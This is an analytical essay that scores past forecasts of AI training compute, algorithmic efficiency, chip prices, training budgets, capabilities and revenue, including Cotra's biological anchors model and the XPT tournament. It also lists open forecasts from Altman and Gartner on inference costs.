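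The forecast assumed that algorithms would improve 1.3x a year, which implied that computing would grow about 2.8x a year. Computing actually grew 3.6x. Algorithms therefore account for about three quarters of the error in the combined growth rate, in logarithmic terms. Part of the rest is due to longer training runs, which Cotra's model ignored. The combined growth needed was about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 22 years at the forecast rate of 3.6x a year and 12 years at the actual rate of 10.7x. Correcting the algorithmic rate alone would have cut the forecast to 13 years.

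Cotra's main source on algorithms was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown about ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. In 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, a 2012 network, to train to the same accuracy. The computing needed had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7x a year. Cotra lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for transformative AI.

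According to Astral Codex Ten, later research showed that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become easy, and most of the simple efficiency gains had already been made, while frontier models still had a lot of room to improve. Cotra's adjustment therefore went in the wrong direction. But the adjustment mattered less than the choice of source, since using 1.7x unadjusted would have removed only about 30% of the error in the algorithmic rate.

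In the scaling experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, a developer whose training runs never grew would have gained only about 1.3x a year from better algorithms. If that is right, Cotra's 30% may have been a reasonable estimate for a constant amount of computing, but she applied it to an industry that was expanding fast.

Cotra had warned readers that algorithmic progress was the part of the model that had received the least thought. Even so, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the two researchers behind the GPU forecast, objected in 2022 that Cotra's model was overconfident because it treated the rates of improvement in chips and algorithms as single numbers instead of ranges.

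### What the forecasting tournament expected

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with Cotra's assumptions. Just over 30 superforecasters answered each relevant question.

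| Quantity | Cotra | XPT superforecasters, median | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ by 2023 |
| Yearly growth in operations per dollar | 32% | 18% | 32% over the long run, 49% from 2023 to 2025 |
| Most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | about $50 million in 2022, $400 million by early 2025 |
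| Yearly growth in that spending | 32% | 9% | more than 100% up to early 2025 |
| Yearly gain from algorithms | 22% to 41% | 54%, for image recognition | about 200% |

The growth rates in the two forecast columns apply mostly to the years after 2024, so it is too early to judge them. The forecast levels can be judged now, and the superforecasters did worse than Cotra on both. GPT-4 cost more to train in 2022 than they expected the most expensive run to cost by the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost about 11 times the superforecasters' figure and 40% of Cotra's. Companies rarely disclose training costs, and Cotra expected the largest runs to remain unreleased, so the most expensive run could have cost more.

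Cotra estimated spending by asking how much a company would pay if it expected to build transformative AI, with a ceiling of 1% of GDP. Many XPT forecasters instead estimated the current cost and multiplied it by a modest factor. In Hadshar's comparison, putting the XPT forecasts into Cotra's model moved the median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090, and the biggest reason was the forecasters' lower growth rate for spending.

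Out-of-date prices caused errors in both forecasts. Some XPT forecasters used such old data that they predicted a future price for computing higher than buyers were already paying. The XPT question also asked about retail prices, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that big companies get. Cotra's original 2020 forecast for 2025 was 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, about a tenth of what Epoch AI estimated for the best chips in 2023. It assumed an older chip, public rental prices and a utilisation of one third. A newer chip was 2 to 3 times as powerful, large buyers paid a half to a third as much, and utilisation had risen to about half. Together these corrections multiply the forecast by 6 to 14, and in 2022 Cotra raised it 9.5-fold. The growth rate had been sound, as it was in the official solar scenarios that started from old prices.

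The superforecasters were closer than Cotra on algorithms, mainly because they forecast ImageNet itself and did not adjust for harder tasks. Their 54% was still far below 200%.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave the progress AI made on four tests an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts in the field. But the superforecasters were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which they expected to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024. It cost $7.50.

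Individual participants also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat the rule. This supports extrapolation only weakly, because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. A rule that assumed no change also beat the individuals, even though nobody would use it to forecast AI prices.

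### Training runs that grew tenfold a year

OpenAI's "AI and Compute" (2018) found that the computing used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Before that, it had doubled about every two years. The computing used grew 300,000-fold in the about five years from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go.

Cheaper chips can explain little of this growth. At 32% a year, they would contribute a factor of 4. Most of the growth came from researchers learning to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. AlexNet's developers trained it on two GPUs in less than a week. Between 2014 and 2016, large runs used 10 to 100 GPUs, and later methods could use many more.

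OpenAI argued that the trend could continue for several more years and warned against being confident that it would stop soon. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told a US House committee that the company expected the trend to continue for five more years with existing types of hardware.

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) calculated how long the growth in computing could continue before it became unaffordable. Computing per run was growing tenfold every year, while chips were getting ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. If a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, the trend would reach that limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. If the US government could spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the trend would reach that limit in 5 to 6 years.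 Specialised chips a thousand times cheaper would add another 3 or 4 years. Each of these estimates is a few months too long because of a small error in converting the growth rates.

In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology similarly argued that cost, chip supply and engineering difficulties would end the trend within a few years at most, and that the slowdown might already have begun.

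The slowdown began almost as soon as OpenAI described the trend. According to *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the computing used in the largest training run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase. Growth then picked up again. Over the longer period, training computing has doubled about every six months, or grown roughly 4x a year.

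If the 2018 trend had continued at 10x a year, the largest training run in late 2026 would take about 1.6 × 10³² operations, a billion times as many as AlphaGo Zero used. At November 2026 chip rental prices, and with every chip running at peak speed, it would cost $160 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year.

The sceptics were right that the trend had to end, but budgets probably didn't end it. When growth paused, the largest runs cost around $10 million, about 1/2,000 of Carey's limit for a company. Carey had presented the limits as upper bounds and said growth might stop sooner. More likely, growth paused because much of the early growth had come from a one-time move from a couple of graphics cards to large clusters. Lohn and Musser had an easier task than the earlier sceptics because by 2022 they could see that growth had slowed.

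Budget limits also rose. Carey based the $20 billion limit on Amazon's and Google's 2017 research budgets. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, five technology companies spent $230 billion on capital investment.

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Neil Thompson and colleagues fitted the relation between error and computing on specific tasks across published models, then extrapolated it. They warned that cutting the error on ImageNet from 11.5% to 5% would take about 10²⁸ operations and $100 billion.

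Nobody has tested that projection by spending the money. The best published models had only reduced the error to about 9% by 2022, and by then most of the growth in training budgets was going to language models. The $100 billion is best read as the cost of reaching the result through more computing alone, because the projection kept methods and chip prices as they were. The paper concluded that further progress would need much more efficient methods. With algorithms for image recognition improving 2.5x a year and chips 1.32x, the cost of the same result would fall to under $100 million in six years. Even the full $100 billion is less than half of what the five companies invested in that one quarter of 2026.

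### Errors about capability, revenue and cost

More recent forecasts cover shorter periods and mostly concern AI capabilities and revenue. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI helped analyse the answers. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, which made them far more bullish than the public. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the following 18 months, including some from a panel of experts and superforecasters.

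| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, a computer security test, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% a year early |
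| Length of task completed 80% of the time, end of 2026 (most of the panel) | 3 hours | reached in April |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | $16 billion a year | $30.4 billion |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion a year | $100 billion by July |

The AI Digest respondents forecast AI capabilities well over one year, with errors in both directions. The panel did much worse, although it made its forecasts later. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, blames two mistakes for the early misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, but Todd's forecasts assumed a rate halfway between the old and the new. Todd also read test scores on the wrong scale. At low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a low score can rise very fast.

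The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

The AI Digest respondents underestimated revenue by a factor of 1.9, partly because of another outdated baseline. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total was about $6.4 billion by December. The outdated baseline accounts for a factor of 1.36, and faster growth than respondents expected accounts for the other factor of 1.4. Epoch AI puts more weight on growth, because many respondents seem to have multiplied the baseline by only 2 or 3, while revenue rose about 4.8-fold.

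*AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid progress, also underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

None of these results measures the accuracy of price or cost forecasts. Revenue is a poor substitute because it is price multiplied by quantity, so it can grow quickly while prices collapse, as it has among the businesses in Ramp's data. An underestimate of revenue is better evidence about the amount of computing that companies will be able to afford, which is what the XPT forecasters got most wrong.

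But errors in capability forecasts carry over into cost forecasts, because the price of a capability can start falling only once some model has it. Todd expected a score of 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and models came close to it more than three years early. If the price of that performance falls by a factor of five each year after it first appears, predicting its arrival three years too late makes the forecast price for 2030 more than 100 times too high, even if the predicted rate of decline is right.

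### Mistakes that recur

Forecasters most often went wrong by extending one factor and holding the others still, and the direction of the error depended on which factor they chose. OpenAI extended the growth in total computing without separating the part that came from one-time changes, and so predicted too much growth. Thompson and colleagues projected the computing needed to reach lower error rates with methods and prices fixed, which made those error rates look unaffordable. A price forecast has the same weakness if it extends the fall in token prices but leaves out how many tokens a task will use.

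Estimated rates of efficiency improvement also depend heavily on the task used to measure them. Cotra's rate was too low for frontier models because it came from old, easy targets. Today the greater risk is overestimating the rate, because prices have fallen fastest at the highest scores. A forecaster who extends the rate for a newly reached score over ten years will probably predict too large a fall.

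A third mistake is to treat a budget limit as a technical one. A board can decide to spend ten times as much, unlike a physical limit such as the size of atoms, which no one can change. Companies can also choose not to spend, as those that could have paid for much larger training runs in 2018 did. OpenAI correctly pointed out that year that absolute limits remained far away, since the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, but this was little help in predicting what anyone would spend. Spending needs its own forecast, with a wide range, and it can depart from its trend faster than chips or algorithms can.

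### Forecasts still open

In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. As a forecast, this has been fairly accurate for buyers who always switch to the cheapest suitable model. Roodman estimates a fall of 13x a year since 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues found falls of 4.7x to 11.7x a year for frontier models. The forecast has been far too optimistic for the list price of a typical model at a given capability, which Zhu found fell only 1.7x a year. At Altman's rate, the cost would fall a hundredfold in the two years to February 2027.

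The research firm Gartner expects inference to cost 90% less by 2030. But in August 2026 it also predicted that the inference cost of an agentic workflow, a job done by an AI agent, would rise more than fivefold through 2028 (Gartner, 2026). It attributes the rise to agents using far more tokens than chatbots, and often more expensive ones. A task sent to a reasoning agent already costs the provider at least five times as much as a basic chatbot reply.

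A 90% fall by 2030 is a cautious forecast. It requires costs to fall by only 1.6x a year if counted from 2025, or 1.8x from 2026. If chips keep improving by 32% to 49% a year, they alone would provide a 4x to 7x improvement over five years, compared with the 10x required. At these rates, the cost of a unit of inference would fall about 3x to 4x by the end of 2028. For a workflow to cost five times as much by then, it would have to use roughly 15 to 19 times as much inference. That is plausible, given how fast the length of tasks that agents can complete has grown.

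| Forecast | When to check it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a given level of AI falls 10x a year (Altman) | every February | about right for the cheapest model, too fast for typical list prices |
| Cost of an agentic workflow rises more than 5x (Gartner) | end of 2028 | too early to score |
| Inference costs 90% less (Gartner) | 2030 | too early to score, but needs only a modest rate |
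| Price of computing and largest training budget (XPT) | end of 2030 | the 2024 forecasts were far too pessimistic |

Over the next decade, we will also be able to check the forecasts of when public text will run out, when GPUs will reach their physical limits and how much electricity AI will have in 2030.

The forecast of a fivefold rise will be the hardest to check, because a workflow in 2028 may do a week's work, while one in 2026 did an hour's. Gartner's forecast and Altman's could both be right, because Gartner's covers whatever companies typically ask agents to do, while Altman's covers the same job from year to year.
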